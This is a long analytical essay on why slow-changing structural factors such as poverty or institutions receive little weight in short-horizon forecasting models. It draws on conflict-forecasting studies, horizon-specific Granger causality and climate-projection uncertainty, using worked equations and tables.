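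Including a lagged outcome can also shrink a factor's estimated coefficient when the noise persists. Keele and Kelly, who used simulations to study lagged outcomes in political data, describe this as a downward bias in the coefficients of the other explanatory variables. In the worked system, suppose that 30% of each month's noise carries over into the next month's. A regression on *y* and *s* would then give *s* a weight of 0.055 at *h* = 1 instead of its true immediate effect of 0.1, because the weight on *y* would also reflect the persistence of the noise. With only these two covariates, 0.055 is still the best weight for forecasting.

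### Within one country, a fixed factor looks like a constant

The calculations so far assume that the forecaster fits one model to many countries. Many conflict models, including those of Attinà and colleagues and of Iacus and colleagues, are fitted to one country at a time. In a single country, the term 0.1$s_i$ is the same every month, so the data cannot separate it from the intercept. A lasso will give *s* a weight of zero however large its effect is, because the intercept can absorb that effect without a penalty.

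Iacus and colleagues also fit a separate DynAttn model to each cell of a grid with squares roughly 50 kilometres wide. They standardise each covariate using its mean and standard deviation in that cell up to the forecast date. A cell's distance to the capital never changes, so subtracting the mean gives zero in every month. The standard deviation is also zero, and the software has to replace the resulting 0/0 with some number, normally zero. The gate then multiplies zero, so its size doesn't affect the forecast, and only the penalty acts on the gate, shrinking it.

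In the cells of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda and Burundi, the structural covariates, including population, land use and distance to the capital, had gates between 0.00 and 0.13, while those for recent and nearby violence had gates between 0.35 and 0.50. Iacus and colleagues conclude that the structural factors add little once the model accounts for recent violence. That may be true of population, which changes over time. But the model's design is enough to explain the low gate for distance to the capital, so that gate is not evidence of how useful distance would be in a model that compared cells with each other.

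Even factors that do change usually change very little during the training period. *The right kind of variance*, a 2014 Predictive Heuristics blog post about forecasting political conflict, reports that countries' average GDP per person has a standard deviation of $15,400 around a global mean of $10,684, while GDP in a given country typically changes by about 2% a year, plus or minus 6%. If the 6% is a 95% margin, as the post states, the standard deviation of the annual change is about 3%, or $320 for a country at the global mean. That is about 1/48 of the standard deviation between countries.

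The post compares covariates by splitting their variance into two parts. With $x_{c,t}$ for the value in country *c* at time *t*, $\bar x_c$ for the country's mean and $\bar x$ for the overall mean,

$$\sum_{c,t}(x_{c,t} - \bar x)^2 = \sum_{c,t}(\bar x_c - \bar x)^2 + \sum_{c,t}(x_{c,t} - \bar x_c)^2$$

The first term on the right is variation between countries, and the second is variation within countries over time. In the worked system, all the variance of *s* is between countries, while the variance of *y* is half between countries and half within them. In monthly data from 2001 to 2013, GDP, measures of political regime and the number of excluded ethnic groups varied mainly between countries. Counts of protests and of clashes between governments and dissidents varied about equally between and within countries.

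A covariate that hardly varies over time can't forecast when something will happen in a given country. Variation alone doesn't make a covariate useful, though, as the post's example of random noise shows.

### Constants and standardisation remove the factor

Forecasters who pool many countries can remove a structural factor by adding fixed effects, a separate constant for each country. The worked system becomes

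$$y_{i,t+1} = 0.9\,y_{i,t} + \alpha_i + e_{i,t+1}, \qquad \alpha_i = 0.1\,s_i$$

and *s* adds nothing once the constants are in the model. The effect of poverty is still in the forecast, but it is now part of $\alpha_i$, where it is mixed with the effects of everything else that distinguishes one country from another.

Mueller and Rauh (2018), in *Reading Between the Lines*, used these constants to separate forecasts of where conflict will break out from forecasts of when. They rebuilt five published models, added country constants, and forecast the start of civil wars one year ahead, using only data available at the time. They then evaluated the forecasts again without the constants, so that only changes within countries could contribute. The AUC of a model based on standard economic and political variables fell from 0.79 to 0.64. A model with only country constants had an AUC of 0.81, higher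 than three of the five published models, but its AUC fell to 0.46 without them.

According to Mueller and Rauh, forecasters typically omit country constants, which is why slow variables so often appear important in their models. The same factor can therefore rank near the top or drop out, depending on whether the model has constants.

A factor's relationship with the outcome can also differ in direction between comparisons across countries and comparisons within one country over time. In Mueller and Rauh's example, more democratic countries are less likely to have a civil war the following year, but a country's democracy score tends to be higher just before a civil war starts. A model that learns from differences between countries will rate such a country as relatively safe just before war breaks out.

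Some neural networks remove the level of a series from each input window, the stretch of recent data they forecast from. *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) distinguishes between standardising a whole dataset with one mean and spread, which preserves differences between countries, and standardising each window with its own, which removes them. In *CycleNet* (2024), the model standardises each window and then reverses the standardisation on its forecast. *CycleNet* reports that leading forecasting models such as PatchTST and iTransformer have widely adopted similar techniques, because the mean of a series often shifts between the training period and the forecast.

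If the forecaster applied reversible instance normalization to the worked system, the normalised *s* would be zero in every window. The mean of *y* over a long window is close to *s*, and the model adds that mean back at the end, so the forecast includes the effect of poverty without giving poverty any weight. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026) mentions the risk of losing relevant information when normalising. The loss may be small for a forecaster with a long window, but it leaves anyone interpreting the weights with no information about fixed factors.

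### Annual data cannot time monthly events

Governments and international agencies publish many structural variables, including GDP, population and military spending, once a year. In a monthly dataset, such a variable keeps the same value for twelve months and then changes, so a forecast based on it alone is the same for every month of the year.

In the worked system, monthly violence varies around its average for the calendar year with a variance of 0.31. A forecast that stays constant through the year therefore has an average squared error of at least 0.31, even if it predicts the annual average perfectly. Forecasting the coming month from last month's violence alone gives an error of 0.195.

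More frequent measurement would not help much with slow-moving variables. According to Predictive Heuristics, monthly GDP figures would likely add some fluctuations around a trend that still changes slowly.

### With little data, dropping a true cause lowers the error

With fewer than about 400 observations, leaving poverty out of the model for group B improved the forecasts, because estimating its weight added more error than poverty removed. Shmueli reports the general condition under which a linear regression predicts better without some of its true covariates. Leaving out *q* of them lowers the expected error if

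$$q\sigma^2 > \beta_2^{\top} X_2^{\top}(I - H_1)X_2\,\beta_2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $X_2$ holds the data on the omitted covariates and $\beta_2$ their true coefficients. The matrix $I - H_1$ removes the part of $X_2$ that the remaining covariates can predict. With one omitted covariate and *n* observations, the right-hand side is approximately *n* times the squared coefficient times the variance of the covariate that the others leave unexplained.

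At *h* = 1 in the worked system, the condition is 0.19 > *n* × 0.01 × 0.5, which holds if *n* is below 38. With fewer than 38 observations, each from a different country, the forecaster does better on average by leaving *s* out, even though *s* is a true cause that accounts for half the variance of violence. At *h* = 12 the weight on *s* is 0.72 instead of 0.1, and leaving it out is better only with fewer than four observations.

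Shmueli lists situations that favour omitting covariates: very noisy data, small coefficients on the omitted covariates, strong correlation among the covariates, and a small sample or a narrow range of the omitted variables. A structural factor at a short horizon often meets several of these conditions. In the worked example, *s* has a coefficient of 0.1, and its correlation with current violence is 0.71.

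A dataset that pools most of the world's countries has more than 38 observations in a single month, so estimation error alone would not be a good reason to drop *s* from a model fitted to it. Estimation error matters far more for models of one country. Suppose that *s* drifts within the country with a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of its spread between countries. Even if this drift is unrelated to current violence, including *s* improves the forecast only with more than 0.19/(0.01 × 0.01) = 1,900 months (about 158 years) of data. Attinà and colleagues had at most 368 months.

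Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, state the rule as keeping a variable if its noncentrality, roughly its average *t*-statistic over many samples, exceeds 1. In the worked system, the noncentrality of *s* at *h* = 1 reaches 1 at 38 observations and 1.96, the usual 5% significance threshold, at about 146. Between these sample sizes, *s* improves the forecast on average but fails the significance test in more than half of all samples.

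Castle and colleagues found that the rule still applies when the data contain a sudden structural break, and concluded that forecasters should select variables with a looser test than the conventional one. They caution that keeping an irrelevant variable can make forecasts worse if the variable's average shifts.

A forecaster may also have to leave out a cause because its value is not yet known. In Shmueli's example, the barrel affects a wine's quality, but a forecast made while the grapes are still on the vine can't use it.

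## What have conflict forecasters found about structural factors?

In 2010, a well-known political science model forecast civil wars and collapses of democracy two years ahead, mostly from slow-moving variables. By 2025, a much more detailed model gave such variables almost no weight, and two researchers concluded that slowly changing conditions do not drive conflict. Much of this change comes from differences in what the forecasters predicted and which countries they included.

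### Early models built on structure

Goldstone's team worked for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), they studied the onset of civil wars, mass killings and sudden collapses of political institutions from 1955 to 2003. Onsets are rare (141 in about 7,500 country-years), so they used a design from medical research on rare diseases. They compared 117 countries on the way to instability with three times as many stable countries from the same region and year, using data from two years before the onset.

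A model with only four variables correctly classified about 80% of the onsets of instability and 82% of the stable cases. The variables were the type of regime, infant mortality, state discrimination against a minority, and whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts. The odds of instability were 37 times higher in partial democracies with bitterly opposed factions than in full autocracies, and nearly seven times higher for a country at the 75th percentile of infant mortality than for one at the 25th. Accuracy fell only to 75% when the data came from four years before the onset.

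Not all four variables are structural, since a neighbour's war can start within months. But infant mortality and discrimination usually change slowly, and they predicted instability well partly because Goldstone and colleagues considered only countries that had been stable for at least three years. A lagged outcome would have been zero for all of these countries, so it could not have replaced infant mortality as a predictor.

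National income and population predicted instability in a rival model, but lost statistical significance when added to the model by Goldstone and colleagues. Income may have lost significance because the model already included infant mortality, and both reflect how developed a country is. Goldstone and colleagues also pointed out that mountains may give rebels places to hide, but are of little use for forecasting near-term instability because they do not change.

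They were less careful about regime type. They concluded that institutions predict instability better than economic conditions do, and found this hopeful because governments can sometimes reform institutions. That hope assumes that reforming institutions would reduce instability, which classification accuracy does not support. They did rule out the possibility that the regime categories merely recorded existing unrest, since adding direct measures of protest and violence left the estimates for regime type almost unchanged.

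### Structure or escalation?

Later researchers could test whether events forecast war better than slowly changing conditions do. They used event data, which are records of individual protests, arrests, clashes and statements, usually extracted from news reports. *The shape of things to come?* (2017) compared the two as predictors of the onset and end of civil conflicts. Models with measures of group grievances, most of which change little over time, did better than models based only on events. Adding event data to the grievance measures improved the forecasts somewhat.

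In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis (2020) used event data to build a small model of escalation, which forecast the onset of civil war over windows of one and six months. Its AUC was 0.82 for one month and 0.85 for six, and it beat models based on countries' structural characteristics. Blair and Sambanis concluded that "process can substitute for structure" over short windows.

Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, reanalysed the results and found that the ranking depended on how Blair and Sambanis had calculated the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of onsets a model predicts against the share of non-onsets it wrongly flags as the warning threshold changes. When onsets are rare, the curve rises in a few large steps. Blair and Sambanis had smoothed the curve, and without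 smoothing several of the alternatives beat the escalation model. Beger and colleagues also reported that two of the structural alternatives were set up incorrectly, and that some forecasts of onsets had been scored against wars already under way.

In their reply, *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?* (2021), Blair and Sambanis rejected the critique and called the smoothing question a minor technical one. A ranking that changes with the smoothing does not reliably show which kind of variable forecasts better. Even if the original ranking were correct, it would not show that structural factors have no effect, since poverty or discrimination could cause the protests and repression that lead to war.

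### Near-zero weights in DynAttn

Iacus and colleagues trained the forecasting model DynAttn on data from VIEWS (the Violence Early-Warning System, a public conflict-forecasting project). The data combine monthly death counts from 1990 to July 2025 with covariates on past violence, climate, economy, population and geography, for 191 countries and for 13,110 grid cells in Africa and part of the Middle East. The team held back the last twelve months and forecast them at horizons of one to twelve months. For countries, the model's R² was 0.955 at one month and 0.897 at twelve, while competing models often scored below 0.2. The comparison did not include the simplest benchmark, repeating last month's death toll.

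Iacus and colleagues then examined four regional conflicts, concentrating on cells with more than 100 deaths. In the cells of eastern Congo, Rwanda and Burundi, they reported gates of about 0.20 to 0.32 for climate, lower than those for recent violence but higher than those for population, night-time light, land use and distance to the capital. The other regions also had low gates for structural covariates. For each region, they wrote that structural conditions were weak predictors over short and medium horizons but could still be important causes.

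The full list of gates is less tidy than this summary. The table shows the highest average gate in each group of covariates.

| Region | Recent or nearby violence | Climate | Structural factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congo, Rwanda, Burundi | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.36 (agricultural output) |
| Israel, Lebanon, Syria | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.12 (infant mortality) |
| Nigeria, Burkina Faso, Mali | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.02 (pasture) |
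| Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.08 (irrigated crops) |

In the Congo group, the value of national agricultural output had the seventh-highest gate, although it is annual and changes slowly. One measure of recent fighting involving government forces had a gate of 0.002, about the same as population. Because the penalty can drop one of two correlated covariates, a single low gate is weak evidence about violence or structural covariates as a whole.

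Iacus and colleagues attribute the low gate values for structural covariates to the short forecast horizon. This explanation cannot be tested with the gates, which are the same for all twelve horizons, or with the published ablation and elasticity scores, which are averaged over them.

The gates differed between clusters of country models. In one cluster, which includes Russia, Sudan and Israel, past deaths from fighting that involved a government had the highest gates. A second cluster, which includes Ukraine, Mexico and Rwanda, had high gates on a more varied set of covariates. In a third, every gate was close to zero, and Iacus and colleagues concluded that the available covariates did not predict deaths there.

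Within the second cluster, the forecast for Ukraine was most sensitive to life expectancy at birth, while those for Mexico and Rwanda were most sensitive to how efficiently industry had used water four years earlier. The share of Rwandan children with stunted growth had an ablation score above 0.4, similar to several measures of past violence. Iacus and colleagues interpret this as a 40% increase in error, although the plotted scores are only relative.

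Like the low scores, these high scores are poor evidence about what causes violence. War deaths reduce life expectancy, so Ukraine's life expectancy may predict violence partly because the war has already lowered it. Industrial water use seems unlikely to cause deaths in either Mexico or Rwanda. With 123 covariates and a separate model for each country, some slowly changing covariates will follow the trend in violence by chance.

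### Is climate a driver?

Iacus and colleagues are less cautious about high gates than about low ones. In the Sahel and the Horn of Africa, where several climate covariates had gates as high as those for past violence, they call climate a "first-order driver" of casualty risk. They also write that drought and seasonal constraints directly affect how armed groups move and how exposed civilians are. In Congo and the Middle East, they describe climate as an amplifier or modifier of existing conflict. Attinà and colleagues similarly presented the predictors selected by their earlier conflict model as a guide to the "conflict drivers" in each country.

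The gates do not support this contrast between regions. The highest climate gate was 0.33 in Congo, where climate is supposedly only an amplifier, and 0.25 in the Sahel, where it is supposedly a driver. Climate ranked lower in Congo because violence had much higher gates there. An amplifier would also have a larger effect where violence is already under way, but a gate can't represent this because it multiplies the covariate by the same number every month. Gates also have no sign, so they can't be used to tell whether drought raised or lowered the forecast.

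Some of the climate covariates may be proxies. In the Sahel, an indicator for the growing season had one of the highest gates in the group. Fighting could vary with the time of year because of muddy roads, harvest work, school holidays or other factors, and the indicator would predict it in every case.

The case for a causal interpretation is still stronger for rainfall than for most covariates in the model. Violence can ruin an economy or drive people from their homes, but it can't cause a drought within a few months, so reverse causation is unlikely to explain a relationship between drought and later deaths. Comparing dry and wet growing seasons in the same cell would also remove fixed differences between places and give an effect with a sign and a size, which could then be checked for other explanations. Iacus and colleagues' warning against reading predictive relevance as causal importance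 applies equally to their climate results.

### When past violence is enough

Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, tested structural covariates more directly by adding them to a model that already used past violence. They forecast the logarithm of monthly deaths one month ahead, from 2018 to 2024, in about 50 countries with at least 50 months of recorded deaths. They trained three random forests and refitted them every year. The first used only the country's past deaths (the count for each of the previous six months and the total for the last year). The second added income per person, population, ethnic diversity and a democracy score. The third used the same inputs as the second, except for the six monthly counts.

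| Model | Average absolute error | Difference from past violence only |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence only | 0.572 | |
| Past violence and structural covariates | 0.571 | −0.2% |
| Structural covariates and last year's total deaths | 0.742 | +29.8% |

The improvement from the structural covariates was not statistically significant, and results were similar at three and six months ahead. The model in the last row includes the previous year's deaths, which ranked as its most important covariate, so a purely structural model with only the four slow variables might have done even worse.

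Chadefaux and Schincariol explain the result by saying that conflict runs on retaliation, repression and mobilisation, "not by slow-changing structural conditions". They support this with a small model in which violence depends only on its own past:

$$y_t = \rho\,y_{t-1} + \epsilon_t, \qquad X_t = E[y_t] + \eta_t$$

where ρ is between 0 and 1, and ε and η are noise. $X_t$ is meant to be a structural covariate that follows the long-run level of violence. But this equation has no term for a country's own long-run level. Once any starting value has faded, $E[y_t]$ is zero everywhere and $X_t$ is just noise. Structure is useless for forecasting in this model because the model assumes that structure has no effect.

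In the previous section's worked system, poverty accounts for half of the variance in violence. But adding poverty would reduce the typical absolute error by only about 1% for a forecaster who already has a year of monthly data, even if the coefficients and the poverty level were known exactly. A random forest that has to learn from noisy annual figures could easily lose that small gain. An improvement of 0.2% is therefore compatible with a large structural effect as well as with none.

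A better argument for their view does not depend on the forecasting comparison. Deaths in Nigeria surged in 2014 and 2015 as the armed group Boko Haram escalated its attacks, and later declined. Nigeria's terrain and ethnic composition were the same throughout, and its institutions can't have changed nearly as fast as the number of deaths. Something that hardly changes can't by itself explain a rapid rise and fall. Retaliation, recruitment and the time armed groups need to resupply can explain it, and they would also produce the bursts of two to five months that Chadefaux and Schincariol find in their data. A war may also outlast the conditions that started it. Their view is convincing as a claim about monthly changes within countries that are already violent.

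Structural factors can add little to a forecast and still affect how much violence a country has over the long run, because they can change how strongly violence feeds on itself. Suppose that each period's deaths from retaliation are ρ times the deaths in the period before, and that weak courts and police make retaliation last longer, so that ρ is 0.9 in a country with weak institutions and 0.5 in one with strong institutions. An attack that kills 100 people would then lead to 100/(1 − ρ) deaths in total, which is 1,000 in the first country and 200 in the second. A model fitted to one country's history would estimate ρ from past violence and forecast well without any covariate for institutions, even though strong institutions would prevent 800 of the 1,000 deaths in the first country.

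In the "conflict trap", a feedback process that forecasters cite, war weakens institutions and displaces people, which raises the risk of another war. Slow-changing conditions such as institutions are then part of the conflict's internal dynamics, so it makes little sense to treat the two as rival explanations. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) also notes that past violence may be predictive for reasons besides conflict traps and the spread of violence between places.

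Chadefaux and Schincariol acknowledge that structural factors may affect background risk and long-run trends. They advise starting from past violence and adding a covariate only if it is shown to improve the forecast, which is sensible for short-term forecasts. They also argue that forecasts based on income or regime type can lead governments into badly founded interventions, which is a reason for caution with any model whose covariates lack causal support.

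Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, found a similar pattern but explained it differently. They forecast communal violence, such as clashes between farmers and herders, in West African grid cells for each quarter of 2020. Without past conflict in the model, environmental and governance covariates both improved on a baseline of population density and night-time light, and the environmental ones helped more. Once past conflict was included, neither group made a real difference. Results often varied more between repeated runs of the same random forest than between models.

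Their explanation is that past conflict already measures the results of environmental and governance problems. This implies that those problems matter, but the comparison cannot confirm whether they do. When they then calculated SHAP values for the full model, governance ranked well above the environment, reversing the earlier order. The ranking therefore depended both on the method and on whether the model included past conflict.

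Some models with many covariates beat simple ones. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), tree-based models outperformed benchmarks based on conflict history for up to a year ahead. But those benchmarks were also simpler in form, so the gain may not come from structural covariates.

### Predicting where and predicting when

Conflict forecasters try to predict both which places are at high risk and when a particular place will become more violent. A factor that differs between countries but hardly changes over time can help a lot with the first task and very little with the second.

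Goldstone and colleagues tested their model on 1,246 country-years from 1995 to 2004. For each year, they estimated the model using only data from earlier years, applied it to each country's values from two years before, and flagged the fifth of countries with the highest predicted risk.

| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 18 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 |

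Instability began in 7% of the flagged country-years and 0.3% of the others, so the model was very good at finding countries at risk. But about 13 of every 14 warnings were followed by a stable year. Almost half of the countries that entered the riskiest tenth had an onset within five years. At a constant rate, that is about 13% a year, so even these countries would usually be stable in any given year.

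Predictive Heuristics gives the example of Mauritania, which structural models can rate as at risk without predicting when conflict would start. This problem gets worse as the forecast period shrinks from a year to a month.

Common accuracy measures mostly reflect how well a model identifies which countries are prone to conflict. The AUC compares pairs of cases, one with conflict and one without. In a dataset of 191 countries in which most months are peaceful, fewer than one in a hundred of these pairs come from the same country. A model based only on each country's average risk can therefore score well, as Mueller and Rauh's model with only country constants did.

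DynAttn's R² has the same limitation. The R² for each horizon is calculated across countries in a single month, so much of it reflects the difference between countries such as Ukraine, which had 57,166 deaths in the test year, and countries with none.

DynAttn's errors in the grid cells suggest how hard it can be to predict the timing of deaths. In most months, its error was much smaller than that of the official VIEWS forecasts. In the sixth and seventh months of the test, however, its root mean squared errors were 27 and 50 deaths, practically identical to those of VIEWS. Missing about 3,100 deaths in one cell in the sixth month and 5,700 in one cell in the seventh would produce errors of this size across 13,110 cells. The deadliest cell of the year, on the border between Congo and Rwanda, had 8,814 deaths, almost exactly the sum of the two.

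In January and February 2025, when the M23 rebel group captured the Congolese border city of Goma, DynAttn seems to have missed most of the killing there, although its gates for recent violence were highest in this region. That violence was a good sign that the area was dangerous, but not that a major offensive was coming.

In Colombia and Indonesia, Blattman and colleagues similarly found that their models identified persistent hot spots well but predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly, even with two decades of unusually detailed local data. They concluded that the models fell short of a workable early-warning system. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) also argues that models which extrapolate past violence are of little use for forecasting whether a conflict will escalate or calm down. So a high weight on past violence does not mean that a model can predict changes in it.

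The two tasks are hardest to separate in a country with no recent conflict. Mueller (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, identifies conflict outbreaks in previously peaceful countries as a key problem for prevention. Past violence is zero in all these countries, so it cannot rank them, and a structural factor may be among the few covariates that can. Chadefaux and Schincariol excluded most such countries by requiring 50 violent months, and say their findings may not apply there. They suggest combining past violence, to forecast short-term changes, with structural models, to forecast slow ones, but note that structural covariates have a limited record even in forecasting first outbreaks.

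## Do structural factors gain weight at longer horizons?

In the worked system, the weight on poverty rises from 0.10 at a one-month horizon to 0.72 at twelve months, because a change in poverty has had more time to affect violence and today's fluctuation in violence has mostly faded. Whether the weight on a structural factor also rises in other systems depends on how the factor affects the outcome and how long the factor lasts. Econometricians have studied this question with a version of Granger causality defined for a specific forecast horizon.

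### Granger causality at a given horizon

Granger's definition concerns forecasts one period ahead. Renault and Dufour (1998), in *Short Run and Long Run Causality in Time Series*, extended it to any horizon *h*. With the notation from earlier, *X* does not Granger-cause *Y* at horizon *h* if

$$R_h(Y^t, Z^t) = R_h(Y^t, Z^t, X^t)$$

so that the history of *X* does nothing to improve the forecast *h* periods ahead. (The original definition compares only linear forecasts.)

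If *X* and *Y* are the only variables, the new definition adds little, because a variable that is useless one step ahead is useless at every horizon. Suppose the best forecast of next month's *Y* uses only the past of *Y*. To forecast the month after, we can apply the same rule again, with next month's forecast in place of the unknown value, so *X* still has no role. Renault and Dufour showed that with a third variable *Z* in the system, *X* can help at longer horizons even if it is useless one step ahead. The value of *Y* in two months may depend on next month's *Z*, which *X* may help to forecast.

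Dufour and Taamouti (2009), in *Short and long run causality measures*, give an example with numbers. To make it concrete, let *x* be drought, *z* the price of grain and *y* hunger, each measured as a distance from its normal level:

$$y_{t+1} = 0.6\,y_t + 0.8\,z_t + \text{noise}$$
$$z_{t+1} = 0.1\,z_t + 0.6\,x_t + \text{noise}$$
$$x_{t+1} = 0.4\,x_t + \text{noise}$$

Drought does not appear in the first equation. A forecaster who knows this month's hunger and grain price therefore gains nothing from drought data when forecasting next month's hunger. For the month after, we substitute the first two equations into each other and get

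$$y_{t+2} = 0.36\,y_t + 0.56\,z_t + 0.48\,x_t + \text{noise}$$

The weight of 0.48 on drought is the product of the two links, 0.6 from drought to prices and 0.8 from prices to hunger.

Repeating the substitution gives the weights at longer horizons. The last column shows the weights if *x* never changes, as with a structural factor, and the other two equations stay the same.

| Horizon *h* | Weight on *y* | Weight on *z* | Weight on *x* if it fades | Weight on *x* if it never changes |
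|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 1.22 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.33 |

The weight on drought peaks at a three-month horizon and has almost disappeared at one year, because the drought has ended by then. The weight on the fixed factor keeps growing towards its long-run effect. Drought and the fixed factor act on hunger through the same links, and a forecaster who looked only one month ahead would drop both.

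Dufour and Taamouti also propose a measure of how strong this kind of causality is at each horizon, since a test shows only whether it is detectable in a given sample. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the two forecast errors, $\ln[R_h(Y^t, Z^t)/R_h(Y^t, Z^t, X^t)]$. In the worked system, for a forecaster who knows only current violence, the measure for poverty is 0.03 at one month and 0.25 at twelve.

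### Interest rates and growth

A similar pattern appears in US economic data. In *Short run and long run causality in time series*, Dufour, Pelletier and Renault (2006) used monthly figures from 1965 to 1996 for bank reserves, the federal funds rate (the interest rate the central bank steers), prices and GDP. They tested every pair of variables in both directions at horizons from one to 24 months. The table gives the p-values for the federal funds rate and GDP growth in both directions.

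| Horizon (months) | Does the interest rate help forecast GDP? | Does GDP help forecast the interest rate? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.262 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.033 |
| 7 | 0.006 | 0.263 |
| 13 | 0.001 | 0.319 |
| 18 | 0.040 | 0.898 |
| 24 | 0.286 | 0.860 |

GDP helps to forecast the interest rate up to five months ahead, while the interest rate helps to forecast GDP seven to eighteen months ahead. Someone who tested only one month ahead would conclude that interest rates are unrelated to future growth.

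Dufour and colleagues ran 288 such tests. If no variable helped to forecast any other, about 14 would be significant at the 5% level by chance, but 21 were. Twelve of the 21 are for the interest rate, one at each horizon from seven to eighteen months. Forecasts at neighbouring horizons use much of the same data, so the twelve results aren't independent, but p-values as low as 0.001 make chance an unlikely explanation.

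The standard formula for these tests can also make variables seem to gain relevance at longer horizons when they don't. When Dufour and colleagues applied it to random numbers, a test that should reject 5% of the time rejected 27% at a horizon of one month and 64% at twelve. They therefore computed their p-values by simulation, which brought the rate down to about 5%.

A variable's predictive relevance can also rise and fall more than once as the horizon lengthens. Dufour and Wang (2024), in *Simple robust two-stage estimation and inference for generalized impulse responses*, found that a measure of economic uncertainty helps forecast US economic activity one to three months ahead and again at around 30 months.

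### A short list at one month becomes a long list at twelve

With many variables, these indirect routes multiply. Dettaa and Wang, in *Sparse VARs Do Not Imply Sparse Local Projections*, studied sparse vector autoregressions (VARs). A VAR forecasts each variable one step ahead from the recent values of all the variables, and in a sparse VAR most of the weights are zero. Their example has *d* variables in a row, and each depends only on its own last value and those of the next *q* variables, all with the same weight α.

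With *q* = 1 and α = 0.5, the one-step forecast of variable 1 puts a weight of 0.5 on each of variables 1 and 2. Variable 2 depends in turn on variable 3, so two steps ahead the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 on the first three variables. Four steps ahead they are 0.06, 0.25, 0.38, 0.25 and 0.06 on the first five. The largest weight is then on variable 3, which has zero weight in the one-step forecast.

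In general, the number of variables with a non-zero weight at horizon *h* is

$$\min(d,\ qh + 1)$$

With 60 variables and *q* = 3, that is 4 variables at one step, 37 at twelve steps, and all 60 from the twentieth step on.

This is a problem for a forecaster who fits a separate lasso at each horizon. The lasso works best when a few covariates have large weights, but at twelve months the true weights may be numerous and small, in which case the lasso will set many of them to zero. In Dettaa and Wang's simulations of 60-variable systems over 120 or 240 periods, tests based on fitting the lasso directly at each horizon had badly wrong error rates. Their method fits the lasso only one step ahead, uses that model to calculate the weights at longer horizons, and then corrects for the penalty's bias. Its error rates stayed close to 5% at all 24 horizons.

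The method still relies on the one-step model being nearly right, and slow factors are most likely to be dropped at one step. Suppose a lasso drops poverty from the one-month model in the worked system, and the forecaster applies the resulting rule twelve times to forecast a year ahead. The expected squared error is 1.20, compared with 0.92 for the best forecast that includes poverty. Poverty's weight of 0.10 is easy to miss at one month, but omitting it makes the twelve-month error 30% larger.

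Dettaa and Wang also applied their method to the daily volatility of 30 large US stocks from 2008 to 2017, testing for each of the 870 ordered pairs whether one stock's volatility helps to forecast the other's. Around the collapse of Lehman Brothers, the 2010 "flash crash" and the 2011 downgrade of US government debt, the network of predictive links hardly changed at a one-day horizon but became much denser at two weeks. They interpret this as volatility spreading between firms over several days. It could also arise if the same bad news reached some firms' share prices sooner than others', because the volatility of the first stocks to react would then help to forecast that of the rest without affecting it.

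### Carbon dioxide in weather and climate forecasts

Carbon dioxide is a good test case because physics and much independent evidence establish that it warms the planet. But it is nearly useless for forecasting the weather five days ahead. The planet is warming by roughly 0.2 to 0.3°C a decade, or about 0.0003°C in five days, while the temperature in one place can change by 10°C in that time. A weather forecast also starts from measurements of today's atmosphere, which already reflect the warming from past emissions, much as current violence reflects the past effect of poverty.

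Most machine-learned weather models do not take carbon dioxide as an input. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow and colleagues (2024) took leading models trained on present-day weather and tested them in a pre-industrial climate and in one 2.9°C warmer than today's. The models made skilful forecasts in both. Two ran too cold in the warmer climate, so the background state matters somewhat when it is far from the training data.

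Projections for the end of the century are very different. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, split the variance of temperature projections from 15 climate models under three emissions scenarios into three parts. Internal variability, the climate's natural ups and downs, is the fluctuation around a smooth curve fitted to each simulation. Model uncertainty is the spread between the models' curves. Scenario uncertainty is the spread between the scenarios, which comes mainly from not knowing how much greenhouse gas people will emit.

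For averages over the first decade ahead, internal variability makes up 40–60% of total uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty is the largest part almost everywhere and exceeds 70% at high latitudes. Scenario uncertainty is very small for about the first 30 years. By the ninth decade it is the largest part over much of the globe, though model uncertainty is still larger at high latitudes.

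The scenario share measures how much the differences between scenarios add to the spread of projected warming, not how much of the warming carbon dioxide causes. This is dispersion importance in Achen's sense. In the first decades, greenhouse gases drive warming in all three scenarios, but the scenarios hardly differ yet, so their share of the spread is close to zero. Greenhouse gases therefore contribute much more to the level of warming than the share suggests. The share also depends on which scenarios the researchers include. A set with more similar emissions would shrink it without changing the effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide.

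Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis with newer models in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*. They also used seven sets of 16 to 100 runs. Each set came from a single model with slightly different starting conditions, which let them separate natural fluctuations from the response to emissions without fitting a curve. The order was the same for global temperature, with scenario uncertainty becoming the largest part by about the middle of the century. They estimated that the 2009 method could be off by up to 20% for the globe and up to 50% for smaller regions such as the British Isles. Projections differed more between models in the newest generation than in the previous one.

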